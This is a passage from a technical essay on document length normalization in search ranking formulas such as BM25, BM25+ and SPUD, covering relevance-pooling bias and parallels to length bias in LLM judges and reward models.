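Even at $b=0$, with no length correction, four occurrences of "kettle" add only 1.7 times as much to the score as one does. This limit on repetition isn't enough to put the documents in the right order, but the length correction is.

Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 cuts the points for "kettle" by 19% and those for "descale" by 35%. The cut is smaller for "kettle" because its count is already on the flat part of the curve. The larger cut for "descale" is harmless in an advertisement, where one stray mention of descaling is weak evidence of relevance. But a long household manual with one good paragraph on descaling would lose points in the same way.

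### Correcting inside the score or afterwards

Robertson and Walker also tried a length correction that leaves the word weights alone and adjusts the total. The reason is the one that Cummins and O'Riordan later gave for their adjustment: a missing query word counts more heavily against a long document. Robertson and Walker approximated this by adding

$$k_2\times n_q\times\frac{\bar L-L}{\bar L+L}$$

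to the score, where $n_q$ is the number of words in the query and $k_2$ is another constant to find by trial. The term is zero for a document of average length, positive for shorter ones and negative for longer ones.

They compared the formulas on about 743,000 documents from the first two TREC disks, using topics 101–150. Even the short version of these queries averaged 30 words. BM1, the baseline, uses only the rarity weights of the query words a document contains and ignores how often they occur. The other formulas use $k_1=1$:

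| Formula | Treatment of counts and length | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| BM1 | Ignores both | 0.199 |
| BM15 | Uses counts, ignores length | 0.214 |
| BM15 with the added term, $k_2=1$ | Uses counts, adjusts the total for length | 0.229 |
| BM11 | Corrects counts for length | 0.300 |

Adjusting the total added 0.015 to BM15, while correcting the counts added 0.086, nearly six times as much. Adjusting the total as well did not help BM11, which already corrects the counts. BM11 stayed at 0.300 with $k_2=1$ and fell to 0.275 with $k_2=5$. Robertson and Zaragoza later described this adjustment as unimportant and left it out of their version of BM25.

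A likely reason is that the added term subtracts the same amount from every document of a given length, whether the document scored by repeating one word or by matching many query words once each. BM11 instead adjusts the word counts, which padding inflates.

The comparison is a little unfair because the added term was designed to have a tiny effect. With the logarithms Okapi used, a word found in one document in a thousand had a weight of about 100. For a 30-word query and a document of twice the average length, setting $k_2=1$ subtracts only 10 points from the total score. Robertson and Walker report that small values of $k_2$ helped BM15, but 1 is the only such value they give results for.

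With the long version of the queries, which averaged 81 words, BM1 scored 0.085, BM15 0.074 and BM11 0.263. BM15, which counts occurrences without allowing for length, did worse than BM1, which doesn't count them. The formulas ranked in much the same order on two other sets of 50 queries and on two other collections, so the finding doesn't depend on these queries.

How much length normalization helps depends on how much lengths vary. BM11 and BM15 would give identical scores if all documents were equally long, but the documents tested ranged from a line or two to several hundred thousand words. Responses to a single prompt usually vary much less. A reward model is also harder to correct internally, because it returns only a total, with no word counts to discount. A length penalty subtracted from a reward therefore resembles the weak added term more than it resembles BM11.

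### Separate measures of verbosity and scope

If verbosity and scope need different corrections, the obvious step is to measure each one. Amit Singhal and colleagues had in effect done this in 1996, when they corrected separately for the number of different words in a document and for its average term frequency. The number of different words is a sign of scope. Average term frequency is the document's length divided by that number. It is high when a document keeps using the same words, so it is a sign of verbosity.

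By this measure, the kettle advertisement, document B, is hardly verbose. It has 47 words, 39 of them different, so each different word appears 1.2 times on average. The 14 words of document A are all different, so its average is 1. B is more than three times as long mainly because it also covers colors, guarantees and toasters. The children's book *Green Eggs and Ham*, an example from *A Study of Retrieval Models for Long Documents and Queries* (Cummins, 2016), is much more verbose. It has about 750 words but only 50 different ones, for an average of 15.

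Na (2014), in *Two-Stage Document Length Normalization for Information Retrieval*, made the separation explicit by writing length as a product:

$$\text{length}=\text{verbosity}\times\text{scope}$$

Dividing a document's length by any measure of its scope gives a measure of its verbosity. A program first divides each word count by the document's verbosity, then applies an ordinary formula such as BM25 to the reduced counts, with scope in place of length. This corrects fully for padding but only partly for wide coverage. In Robertson and Zaragoza's view, by contrast, the scope hypothesis in its extreme form is a reason to make no correction. Cummins explains that some correction for scope is needed because a document made by joining the whole collection together would contain the answer to every query but be useless for all of them.

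Na illustrates the difference with a document made of a relevant passage and an irrelevant one, each appearing twice. Adding the irrelevant passage a third time increases verbosity, while adding a new irrelevant passage increases scope. If the added passages are equally long, BM25 lowers the document's score by the same amount in both cases. Na's version of BM25 always lowers the score for the repeated passage but often doesn't for the new one.

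For scope, Na had most success with a measure based on entropy, which works as an effective number of different words. If ten words of text consist of one word used seven times and three others used once, there are four different words, but the effective number is about 2.6, because one word dominates. Here are Na's averages for three TREC collections, with the best $b$ for short keyword queries before and after the first stage:

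| Collection | Length in words | Scope | Verbosity | Best $b$, plain BM25 | Best $b$, two-stage BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBUST (mostly news) | 233 | 108 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| WT10G (web pages) | 400 | 110 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| GOV2 (government web pages) | 691 | 110 | 6.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The average document in GOV2 is three times as long as in ROBUST, yet its scope is almost the same. By this measure, nearly all the difference in length between the collections is repetition. Under the verbosity hypothesis, GOV2 should therefore need the strongest length correction, so it is odd that its best $b$ for plain BM25 gives the weakest. After the first stage, the best values of $b$ are close together across collections. This could matter more in practice than the gain in accuracy, because one setting would suit several collections.

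The gain for BM25 was small. On short keyword queries, mean average precision rose by 1.4% on ROBUST, 6.4% on WT10G and 2.9% on GOV2. Na attributes this to BM25 already discounting repetition to some extent, because its word weights level off. On queries written as short sentences, a different ranking formula without this discount gained 8% on ROBUST and about 15% on each web collection.

Part of that larger gain comes from a better length curve, and only the rest from separating verbosity and scope. Na also tried measuring scope as length raised to a power, which gives a repetitive document and a broad one of the same length the same value. With the square root of length, this measure did as well as entropy on ROBUST for the sentence queries (0.2443 against 0.2440, from a baseline of 0.2260). On GOV2, it produced about half of the gain.

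Lipani, Roelleke and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic approach to normalization in probabilistic models*, went back to length divided by the number of different words and called it verboseness. An earlier version of their method put it directly into BM25, replacing the length factor with

$$(1-b)\times\frac{\text{verboseness}}{\text{average verboseness}}+b\times\frac{\text{length}}{\text{average length}}$$

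The part weighted by $1-b$ depends on repetition here, whereas in plain BM25 it is the same for every document. That earlier work also found that the best $b$ falls as a collection's average verboseness rises, so a developer can estimate $b$ without relevance judgments.

The 2018 experiments gave verboseness its own parameter. On TREC's Ad Hoc 8 collection, BM25 reached an average precision of 0.2433 with standard settings, 0.2614 with tuned settings, and 0.2681 with tuned settings plus verboseness. Tuning raised precision by 7%, and verboseness raised it another 2.6%. On two other collections, verboseness added less than 2%. It added 10% on Ad Hoc 8 for a formula that used raw word counts, which never level off. This fits Na's explanation for the small gains in BM25.

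Cummins proposed a test that any formula should pass: joining a document to a copy of itself adds no information, so its score for any query should stay the same. BM25 and BM25+, a later variant meant to be fairer to very long documents, pass only at $b=1$. In the kettle example, pasting in a second copy of document B raises its score from 2.60 to 2.70 at $b=0.75$, and from 3.36 to 4.24 at $b=0$. Anyone who wants a page to rank higher could exploit this by repeating its text.

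Cummins's preferred formula, SPUD, passes the test. It belongs to a family that retrieval researchers call language models, which are much simpler than LLMs. Each one is a table of word probabilities for a single document. SPUD uses each word's share of the document's length, which copying doesn't change. It also subtracts points for each query word the document lacks, and subtracts more if the document contains many different words.

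The family allows a fairly clean comparison, because two older members each handle only one side of the problem. After tuning on long queries for the WT2G web pages, the mean average precisions were as follows:

| Formula | Corrects for verbosity | Corrects for scope | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinek-Mercer | Yes | No | 0.219 |
| Dirichlet | No | Yes, using total length | 0.260 |
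| SPUD | Yes | Yes, using different words | 0.293 |

BM25 scored 0.248 on the same queries. SPUD also beat the Dirichlet formula significantly on three other collections, without new tuning. The formulas differ in other details, so length treatment may not explain the whole gap. But the gain is much larger than those of Na or Lipani and colleagues for BM25, and the long queries may be part of the reason. Documents lack more of the words in a longer query, and BM25 does not lower a document's score for a missing word.

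### Padding and coverage in a model's answer

LLM judges face the same distinction, and Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether they can make it. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better, so a fair judge should declare a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was a truncated copy of the other, so the longer one really was more complete. For the expanded pairs, the table gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

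| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncated pairs. So three of them rewarded both content and filler, while the other two rewarded only content. With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a margin of six verdicts, which could easily be chance. The truncated answers were also cut mechanically, and an answer that breaks off is easier to spot than a finished one that omits a point.

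A penalty based on length alone can't fix the three judges that favored the expanded answers, because it would push them toward the shorter answer in both sets of pairs and replace one kind of mistake with another. Fixing them requires a measure that distinguishes padding from wider coverage.

The word statistics used in search can't detect repetition that uses different words. "Wait an hour. Leave it to stand for sixty minutes" gives the same instruction twice, but its ten words are all different, so its verbosity is the lowest possible. LLMs can easily pad an answer by rephrasing, so a score should count claims rather than words. Na's equation still works if distinct claims replace scope and words per distinct claim replace verbosity. An answer that makes 10 claims in 200 words uses 20 words per claim. Padding it to 400 words raises that figure to 40, while extending it to 400 words with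 10 new claims leaves it at 20.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests LLMs on questions from citizens, uses half of this method. It subtracts the number of claims in a reference answer from the number in a model's answer. The benchmark calls the difference verbosity, but in Robertson and Walker's terms it is closer to scope. Counting claims was less exact than counting words. The LLMs that split answers into claims generally found two or three more than human annotators did, because they broke compound sentences into smaller pieces. For an answer with five claims, that makes the count about 50% too high.

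Comparing claims with length can reveal changes that length alone doesn't show. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tests how small restrictions, such as a ban on bullet points, affect models' answers. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and checked which of them remained in the restricted one. Without bullet points, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. The difference looks like padding, but some of it may be new claims, since the method counts only those from the unrestricted answer.

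Even people find it hard to identify redundancy. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two of the researchers marked which parts of 500 LLM responses were the minimal answer, additional information or redundant information, among other categories. They disagreed mainly about redundancy, especially where it was mixed in with the minimal answer and additional information.

*ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by how much an LLM can shorten it, without marking or counting anything in it. The LLM writes three shorter versions: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant original sentences, and the original text with every unnecessary word removed. Another prompt checks that the meaning and the names were kept. The score is averaged over the three versions.

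The ConCISE paper tested its score on answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, along with padded versions that GPT-4o wrote with instructions to add no new facts. Three people rated how concise the answers were. The rank correlation between the ConCISE score and their ratings was between 0.47 and 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement), depending on which LLM did the rewriting used to compute the score. When an LLM rated conciseness directly from 0 to 10, the correlation was −0.11. In pairs of answers, ConCISE matched people's choice of the more concise one at least 90% of the time, compared with only 39% for an LLM asked to choose directly.

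The gap is striking because both methods rely on LLMs and differ only in the task. But GPT-4o was instructed to make the padded answers notably longer, so choosing the answer with fewer words might have identified the concise one nearly as often. The test included no long answers whose length was justified. Ghafari and colleagues acknowledge that legally required disclosures in finance or extra explanation in teaching can look redundant and still be necessary.

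Entropy has also returned as a measure. *ENTRA* (2026) uses it to detect redundancy in models' reasoning, such as repeated checks of the same conclusion. Repetitive text is more predictable and so typically has lower entropy. For finished answers, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a related quantity that they call information mass. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), Hu and colleagues argue that longer responses win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. If so, much of the apparent preference for length is a preference for wider coverage. The verbose rewrites in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, can't settle the matter, because they were generated with a prompt for more explanation and context as well as more words.

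More information isn't always better. Borisov and colleagues wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, gave each one a minimal sufficient answer, and measured how many extra characters 76 models produced. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added its diameter and comparisons with other planets. These additions are correct, and many are new claims rather than repetition, so a measure of words per claim would penalize them little. To count them as excess, a score must also include how much information the prompt asked for, which Borisov and colleagues could supply only by choosing questions with an obvious shortest answer.

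## When did length correction penalize long documents too much?

Developers choose the slope of a length correction by its effect on average precision, which depends mostly on the lengths at which relevant documents are common. For very short or very long documents, the same correction is an extrapolation. In the 1996 TREC experiments, searches using the pivoted cosine factor returned very long documents too often, while those using pivoted byte size returned them too rarely.

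Amit Singhal and colleagues examined the cosine error by enlarging the last twenty bins of the plot, which held the 19,856 longest documents. These documents make up less than 3% of the collection, so an error confined to them can easily go unnoticed in an average over all queries. This may also be why softening the byte-size correction raised average precision by less than 1%.

A different slope can't remove such an error. The pivoted factor is a straight line, so a slope that suits documents of half and twice the average length also determines the factor at twenty times the average. With byte size and the best slope of 0.30, that factor is 0.7 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7. If the right value were 4, a slope of 0.16 would give it, but the correction would be too weak for nearly every other document.

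### Very long documents in BM25

BM25 uses the same straight-line correction for length. In *Lower-Bounding Term Frequency Normalization*, Lv and Zhai (2011) repeated the two-curve comparison with BM25 on WT10G, a collection of 1.7 million web pages, using bins of 5,000 pages. BM25 returned very long pages much less often than they were relevant. This happened with both short keyword queries and verbose queries, which describe the same needs in sentences.

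The formula shows why. Lv and Zhai write the part that depends on word counts as

$$\frac{(k_1+1)\,\text{tf}}{k_1B+\text{tf}}$$

where $B$ is the pivoted length factor. The extra $k_1+1$ changes no rankings, but it makes one occurrence in a document of average length worth exactly 1. At $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, one occurrence is worth 0.38 in a document five times the average length, 0.21 at ten times and 0.05 at fifty times. A missing word is worth 0. In the longest documents, then, BM25 hardly distinguishes a query word that occurs from one that doesn't.

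Lv and Zhai found related weaknesses in three other ranking formulas, including pivoted normalization. The worst case was PL2, where a word that occurs in a very long document can get a negative score, so the document scores lower than it would without the word.

### Two constraints and a length limit

Lv and Zhai then wrote down two constraints that any reasonable formula should satisfy:

- **LB1.** Two documents have equal scores for a query. If the user adds a word that only one of them contains, that document should now rank higher, however long it is.
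- **LB2.** A query has two equally rare words. Two documents with equal scores both contain one of these words and lack the other. Replace an irrelevant word in one document with the missing query word, and an irrelevant word in the other with a repeat of the query word it already has. The document that now contains both query words should rank higher, however long it is.

BM25 always satisfies LB1, because a query word that occurs in a document raises its score and a missing word adds nothing. The Dirichlet formula can violate LB1, because it lowers a long document's score for every word in the query. Suppose the average document has 500 words, the formula's constant $\mu$ is 2,000, and the word added to the query makes up a thousandth of all the text in the collection. A document longer than 1,750 words that contains the word once then ranks below an average-length document without it.

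BM25 can violate LB2. Suppose both words in the query "descale kettle" have a rarity weight of 1. A leaflet of average length contains "kettle" once and scores 1 point. A household manual nine times as long contains "kettle" seven times and also scores 1 point, because its length factor is 7. Adding "descale" once to the manual raises its score by 0.23, while adding a second "kettle" to the leaflet raises its score by 0.38. The leaflet then ranks higher, although only the manual mentions descaling.

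The length at which this starts to happen follows from comparing the two gains. In a document of average length, a second occurrence adds $k_1/(k_1+2)$. In a document with length factor $B$, the first occurrence of another word adds $(k_1+1)/(k_1B+1)$. This is the larger of the two only if

$$\text{length}<\left(\frac{2k_1+2}{k_1^2\,b}+1\right)\times\text{average length}$$

At $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, the fraction is 4.4/1.08, or about 4.1, so the limit is 5.1 times the average document length. Raising either parameter lowers the limit. At the milder settings of $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, the limit is 12.7 times the average.

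### A minimum credit for every matched word

Lv and Zhai's solution guarantees a minimum credit for each query word that a document contains. They take the score the word would earn if it occurred $\delta$ times in a document of some fixed length, and add that score whenever the word is present. For BM25 they fix the length at the average, so the addition is $(k_1+1)\delta/(k_1+\delta)$ times the word's rarity weight. That fraction is the same for every document, so they simplify by calling the whole of it $\delta$. The result is BM25+, which multiplies each matched word's rarity weight by

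$$\frac{(k_1+1)\,\text{tf}}{k_1B+\text{tf}}+\delta$$

As a document gets longer, the fraction approaches zero and only $\delta$ remains. LB2 therefore holds at every length if $\delta$ is at least $k_1/(k_1+2)$, the value of a second occurrence in a document of average length. This value is 0.375 when $k_1$ is 1.2 and below 1 for every $k_1$, so a $\delta$ of 1 is always enough. Lv and Zhai recommend 1 as the default. In the example, a $\delta$ of 1 gives the manual 3.23 points and the leaflet 2.38.

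BM25+ leaves most of the length correction unchanged. Two documents that contain the same query words gain the same amount, so their order doesn't change. For a one-word query, BM25+ therefore ranks all matching documents as BM25 does. The constant can change the order only when documents contain different query words, and longer queries allow more of these differences.

Lv and Zhai tuned both formulas on half of the queries and tested them on the other half. These are the mean average precisions, with the standard deviation of document length divided by the average length as a measure of how much lengths vary:

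| Collection | Variation in length | Short queries, BM25 | Short queries, BM25+ | Verbose queries, BM25 | Verbose queries, BM25+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT10G (web) | 2.31 | 0.1879 | 0.1962 | 0.1745 | 0.1850 |
| WT2G (web) | 2.14 | 0.3104 | 0.3172 | 0.2484 | 0.2624 |
| Terabyte (web) | 2.63 | 0.2931 | 0.3004 | 0.2234 | 0.2336 |
| Robust04 (news) | 1.19 | 0.2544 | 0.2553 | 0.2260 | 0.2274 |

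On web pages, BM25+ gained 2% to 4% for short queries and 5% to 6% for verbose ones, all statistically significant. On news, where document lengths vary less, it gained less than 1%. Fixing $\delta$ at 1 worked nearly as well as tuning it. The retrieval curve also moved closer to the relevance curve for long documents, which supports Lv and Zhai's explanation of the gains.

Most of the improvement came from lower in the ranking. The share of relevant documents among the first ten results barely changed, and for short queries it fell slightly on two of the three web collections. A similar fix would therefore be less useful in best-of-n selection, which keeps only the top response.

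Later work suggests that the practical effect is modest. In *Improvements to BM25 and Language Models Examined*, Trotman, Puurula and Burgess trained nine ranking formulas, including BM25 and BM25+, on one Wikipedia collection and tested them on ten others. The trained formulas performed very similarly. In Apache Lucene's issue tracker, a proposal to add Lv and Zhai's earlier fix for the same fault is labeled "minor" and "unresolved".

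### Why verbose queries made it worse

The best settings for BM25 depended strongly on the type of query. The table gives the values Lv and Zhai found, along with the length limit that each pair implies under LB2:

| Collection | Short: best $b$ | Short: best $k_1$ | Short: limit | Verbose: best $b$ | Verbose: best $k_1$ | Verbose: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT10G | 0.3 | 1.0 | 14.3 × average | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 × average |
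| WT2G | 0.2 | 0.8 | 29.1 × average | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.4 × average |
| Terabyte | 0.3 | 1.0 | 14.3 × average | 0.4 | 1.8 | 5.3 × average |
| Robust04 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 23.2 × average | 0.7 | 1.2 | 5.4 × average |

With the settings for short queries, only documents at least 14 times the average length can violate LB2. With the settings for verbose queries, documents four or five times the average length can violate it, and documents of that length are much more common.

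It is odd that $b$ should depend on the query. Cummins points out that the part of a formula that describes documents should change only if the collection does. If different queries need different settings, the part that describes the query is probably missing something. Ariannezhad, Montazeralghaem and colleagues (2017) examined that part in *Improving Retrieval Performance for Verbose Queries via Axiomatic Analysis*. They proposed a constraint on how a query's length should interact with the rarity of its words, showed that BM25 violates it, and changed BM25 to comply. The gains were again largest for verbose queries.

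Cummins and O'Riordan's argument about missing words may explain why BM25 penalizes long documents too much. BM25 can't subtract points for the words a long document lacks, so tuning raises $b$ instead, which also reduces the credit for words the document does contain. The constant in BM25+ restores some of that credit.

### Testing a formula against constraints

LB1 and LB2 extend a method that Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, had introduced. A researcher describes a pair of documents for which the right order is obvious, writes that order as an inequality, and works out with algebra when a formula satisfies it. Three of their constraints concern length:

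- Adding a word that isn't in the query should not raise a document's score.
- Joining a document to copies of itself should not lower its score.
- Adding another occurrence of a query word should raise the score, even though the document gets longer.

Cummins's copying test is a stricter version of the second constraint because it requires equal scores, and BM25 passes it only at $b=1$. HathiTrust's *Practical Relevance Ranking for 11 Million Books, Part 3* quotes Spärck Jones and colleagues' reason for allowing a higher score, which is that a wordier document may elaborate on its subject as well as repeat itself.

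For a later version of pivoted normalization, the constraint on copying sets an upper limit on the slope that can be worked out algebraically before anyone runs an experiment. For example, if a document of average length contains the query word twice, doubling the document lowers its score unless the slope is below about 0.22. Fang and colleagues concluded that the slope should generally be below 0.4. In their experiments, the best slope was never above 0.3, and performance dropped well before the slope reached 1.

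Fang and colleagues also used the method to predict when the original BM25 would fail. That version gave a word a negative rarity weight if more than half of the documents contained it, so each further occurrence lowered the score and most of the constraints failed. They predicted poor results for verbose queries, which contain many common words, and normal results for keyword queries. On Associated Press articles, replacing the rarity weight raised average precision for the longest verbose queries from 0.03 to 0.30 and made no difference for short keyword queries. They had deliberately left common words such as "the" in the queries, so the effect would be smaller in a system that removes them.

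A formula can satisfy every constraint and still be flawed. The modified BM25 satisfied all seven constraints on the list, as Zhai and Fang (2014) point out in *Axiomatic Analysis and Optimization of Information Retrieval Models*, but it still penalized very long documents too much. Lv and Zhai found this flaw by looking at the data, and the constraints that describe it came later.

Violating a constraint doesn't always lead to poor results either. The best BM25 setting in Meng and colleagues' experiments with an AI agent, $k_1=10$ and $b=1$, puts the LB2 limit at only 1.2 times the average length. In web pages as long as theirs, a single occurrence of a word is weak evidence that the page covers the subject, so LB2 may be too strict for such pages.

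Some scoring functions are too complicated to analyze with algebra. To test these, Fang, Tao and Zhai (2011), in *Diagnostic Evaluation of Information Retrieval Models*, edited the documents in a test collection without invalidating the relevance judgments, and measured how average precision changed as the edits got larger. In one test, they joined every document to copies of itself. Averaged over increasing numbers of copies, BM25 kept 93% of its original average precision, pivoted normalization 85% and the Dirichlet formula 83%. In another test, they added meaningless words to each document in proportion to its length. BM25 and pivoted normalization lost no average precision, while the Dirichlet formula kept 83%.

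BM25 was among the best formulas in the copying test at not penalizing long documents too much. Lv and Zhai reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. The results are compatible because BM25's length factor depends only on relative length, which doesn't change when every document is copied the same number of times. The test never produced documents many times longer than the average, which are the ones BM25 fails on.

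### Constraints for a reward model

A reward model has too many parameters for this kind of algebra, but developers can still test it with edited answers by counting how often it ranks a pair in the wrong order at each length. Three constraints from search have useful counterparts for reward models.

**A correct long answer must outrank a wrong short one.** This requirement corresponds to LB1, and a penalty that grows with every token will eventually violate it. Suppose the reward model scores the correct answer 2 points higher, a preference of about 88%. A penalty of 0.005 points per token cancels that lead once the correct answer is 400 tokens longer. BM25 can at worst reduce a word's contribution to zero, but a subtracted penalty has no lower limit. Capping the total penalty below the usual lead of correct answers over wrong ones would serve the same purpose as $\delta$ in BM25+.

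The test needs prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Each prompt needs a short wrong answer and several correct ones, ranging in length from a single line to the longest worked solution that users are likely to see. Developers would plot the correct answer's win rate against the ratio of the two answers' lengths. They should also compare a long wrong answer with a short correct one, because some current reward models favor short answers and others favor long ones.

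**Covering a missing point must raise the score more than repeating one already made.** This corresponds to LB2. Each test uses a prompt with a list of points that a good answer should cover, and two answers, one long and one short, that lack the same point and get equal scores. An editor replaces an irrelevant sentence in each answer with one of equal length. The new sentence makes the missing point in the long answer but rephrases a point already made in the short one. The long answer should now score higher.

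The edits don't change the length of either answer, so a penalty subtracted from the reward can't affect the result, and any failure then comes from the reward model. But dividing the reward by a length factor can cause a failure, because it shrinks the value of the new point more in the long answer, as BM25 shrank the value of "descale" in the manual.

**Padding must not raise the score.** Fang and colleagues required that repeating a document's text not lower its score, because they assumed redundancy doesn't matter. Redundancy does matter in an answer that someone has to read, so the constraint should instead require that an answer followed by a paraphrase of itself score no higher than the original. Soumik's pairs of original and expanded answers are the right kind of data, but they would need to include expansions 1.5, 3 and 10 times as long as the original to show where a correction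 begins to fail.

Editing answers is riskier than editing documents because any edit can change an answer's quality. Under TREC's rules, a document is relevant if any part of it is, so Fang and colleagues could add meaningless words to documents and keep the old judgments. With edited answers, people would have to check at least a sample of the pairs, and the longest answers, where the failures are most likely, take the most time to check.

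## Can the human judgments behind the correction be trusted about length?

If human judgments favor long documents for some reason other than relevance, a length correction fitted to the relevance curve from those judgments will produce scores that favor long documents too. Testing the correction on new queries won't reveal this bias, because the judgments for those queries come from the same process. Preference labels raise the same problem for reward models.

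### How pooling can make long documents look more relevant

TREC's judges read only the pooled documents, so a relevant document that no participating system ranked highly counts as not relevant. Suppose a collection has 1,000 short and 1,000 long documents, and 20 in each group answer a query. If the participating systems tend to rank long documents higher, the pool might contain 16 of the relevant long documents and only 8 of the relevant short ones. The relevance curve then makes long documents look twice as likely to be relevant, although the true chances are equal. A system that retrieves long documents twice as often as short ones will match this curve and score well.

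Pools can miss whole types of documents. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports an example from AQUAINT, a collection of about a million newswire stories. Judges read a pool made up of the top 55 documents per query from each of 50 runs (a run is one system's results for all the queries). Most runs relied heavily on the words in the title of each TREC topic. One run instead used 250 words that were common in relevant documents from an older collection, and contributed 405 relevant documents that no other run had found. Without its own contributions to the pool, its mean average precision (MAP) would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266. A similar system that arrived after the judging would have received the lower score.

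On average, a title word appeared in about 72% of all the relevant AQUAINT documents but in 53% of the documents that only this run found. Buckley and colleagues explain that as a collection grows, documents containing the title words become so numerous that they fill the pool. They measured title words rather than length, but a longer document is more likely to contain any given word, so such a pool may well hold too many long documents.

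Earlier studies had found that longer documents are more likely to be relevant, but they had treated the relevance judgments as complete. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Document Length and Relevance*, Losada, Azzopardi and Baillie (2008) reanalyzed the relationship, allowing for documents nobody had judged. They found that pooling favored longer documents and concluded that the earlier evidence was an artefact of this bias. In comparisons between systems, the bias caused problems for MAP, while another measure, bpref, was relatively robust.

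Bpref (short for "binary preference") ignores unjudged documents. For each document judged relevant, it counts the documents judged irrelevant that rank above it. Suppose the pool for a query contains two relevant documents, both long, and a system returns them at ranks 2 and 4, with short unjudged documents at ranks 1 and 3. Average precision is 0.5, even if the short documents answer the query perfectly. Bpref is 1, because nothing judged irrelevant ranks above either relevant document. Comparing documents within the pool probably also helps. If pooling favors length, both the relevant and irrelevant documents in the pool will be longer than usual, so much of the bias should cancel out.

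Bpref can't detect every problem, though. On two collections of 25 million web pages, MAP and bpref ranked the systems almost identically, but Buckley and colleagues think the judgments for those collections were probably biased too. Nearly all the systems had searched for the same title words, so they had the same bias as the pool.

Losada, Azzopardi and Baillie advise researchers not to tune retrieval models to favor longer documents. They also want designers of new test collections to guard against length bias when assembling the pools.

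### What the 1996 result can still establish

In *Document length normalization* (1996), Amit Singhal described the TREC finding as showing that users are more likely to judge a longer document relevant. The data do show this, but it isn't quite the same as showing that longer documents are more likely to be relevant. The relevance curve shows that long documents were common among the relevant documents TREC identified, but it doesn't cover the relevant documents the pools missed.

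The gains in average precision from pivoted normalization can't show whether the human judgments are right about length, because the gains are calculated from those same judgments. Wilkie and Azzopardi (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias*, showed how such gains can arise. They varied BM25's slope $b$ and measured how easily arbitrary two-word queries retrieved each judged document. On three collections, the settings with higher MAP also tended to make relevant documents easier to retrieve than irrelevant ones, whatever the query (correlations of 0.71 to 0.91). A system can therefore gain by favoring the type of document that judges marked relevant. This is sensible if long documents really are relevant more often, but the gain is spurious if the pool merely contains too many of them.

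An earlier experiment by two of the 2008 researchers is weak evidence that the pool matters. In *An analysis on document length retrieval trends in language modeling smoothing*, Losada and Azzopardi (2007) repeated the two-curve comparison, taking the judgments as given. The Jelinek-Mercer formula returned documents that were too short, so the researchers added a bonus for length. For short queries, the bonus raised MAP by 5% on TREC-8, where Buckley and colleagues saw no sign of serious gaps, and by 24% on AQUAINT, whose pool was biased. A biased pool would produce this difference, but the two collections differ in other ways too.

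At least part of the relationship between length and relevance is probably real. TREC counts a document as relevant if it contains any relevant passage, so a longer document has more chances to qualify. If each page has an independent 1% chance of containing such a passage, a one-page document has a 1% chance of being relevant and a ten-page document has a 9.6% chance. The 2008 study undermines the estimates of how strong the link is, but it does not show that there is no link.

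If the pools do contain too many long documents, the slope of 0.75 fitted for the cosine factor in 1996 would be too low. The right slope would be closer to 1, which leaves cosine normalization unchanged. Lv and Zhai's evidence that BM25 neglects very long web pages is open to the same objection, since it also rests on TREC judgments.

Judging every document wouldn't remove all the doubt, because length may also affect the judges. *Hear Me Out* (2023), a study of relevance judging with spoken documents, summarizes earlier research on this effect. In one experiment, people spent about 10 seconds judging a 100-word document and 25 seconds judging a 1,000-word one. At 40 words per second, they must have been skimming the long ones. Other studies found no significant link between length and judging time.

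Long documents also take users more time to read. Wilkie and Azzopardi (2014), in *A Retrievability Analysis*, compared how unequally different values of $b$ treat documents with how well those values perform. On AQUAINT, inequality had only a weak correlation with MAP (0.27). Its correlation with time-biased gain, a measure that accounts for reading time, was −0.89, so settings that treated documents more equally did better on that measure. This is partly a result of how the measure is defined, since accounting for reading time favors systems that return less text. But it means that a target curve, the relation between length and quality that a corrected score should reproduce, depends on whether the reader's time counts as part of quality.

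### Why annotators may pick the longer response

Annotators compare only the response pairs sampled for them, much as TREC's judges read only the pooled documents. If the longer response usually wins, that may be because it covers more and so is better, because annotators like length in itself, or because the sampling confounded length with something else, such as which model wrote the answer.

Sampling alone can produce a large apparent preference for longer answers. Suppose annotators ignore length and prefer a strong model's answers to a weak model's 70% of the time. If the strong model writes the longer answer in 90% of the pairs, and its chance of winning doesn't depend on length, the longer answer wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to favor length even though no annotator did.

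Ordinary pairs can't separate these explanations, but pairs with controlled length or content can. These are the results to expect if only one explanation holds:

| Comparison | Longer answers cover more | Annotators like length in itself | The better model happens to write more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampled pairs | Longer answer wins | Longer answer wins | Longer answer wins |
| An answer and a padded copy | Padded copy doesn't win | Padded copy wins | Padded copy doesn't win |
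| Two models' answers, matched in length | Better model's lead shrinks | Better model's lead shrinks | Better model's lead remains |

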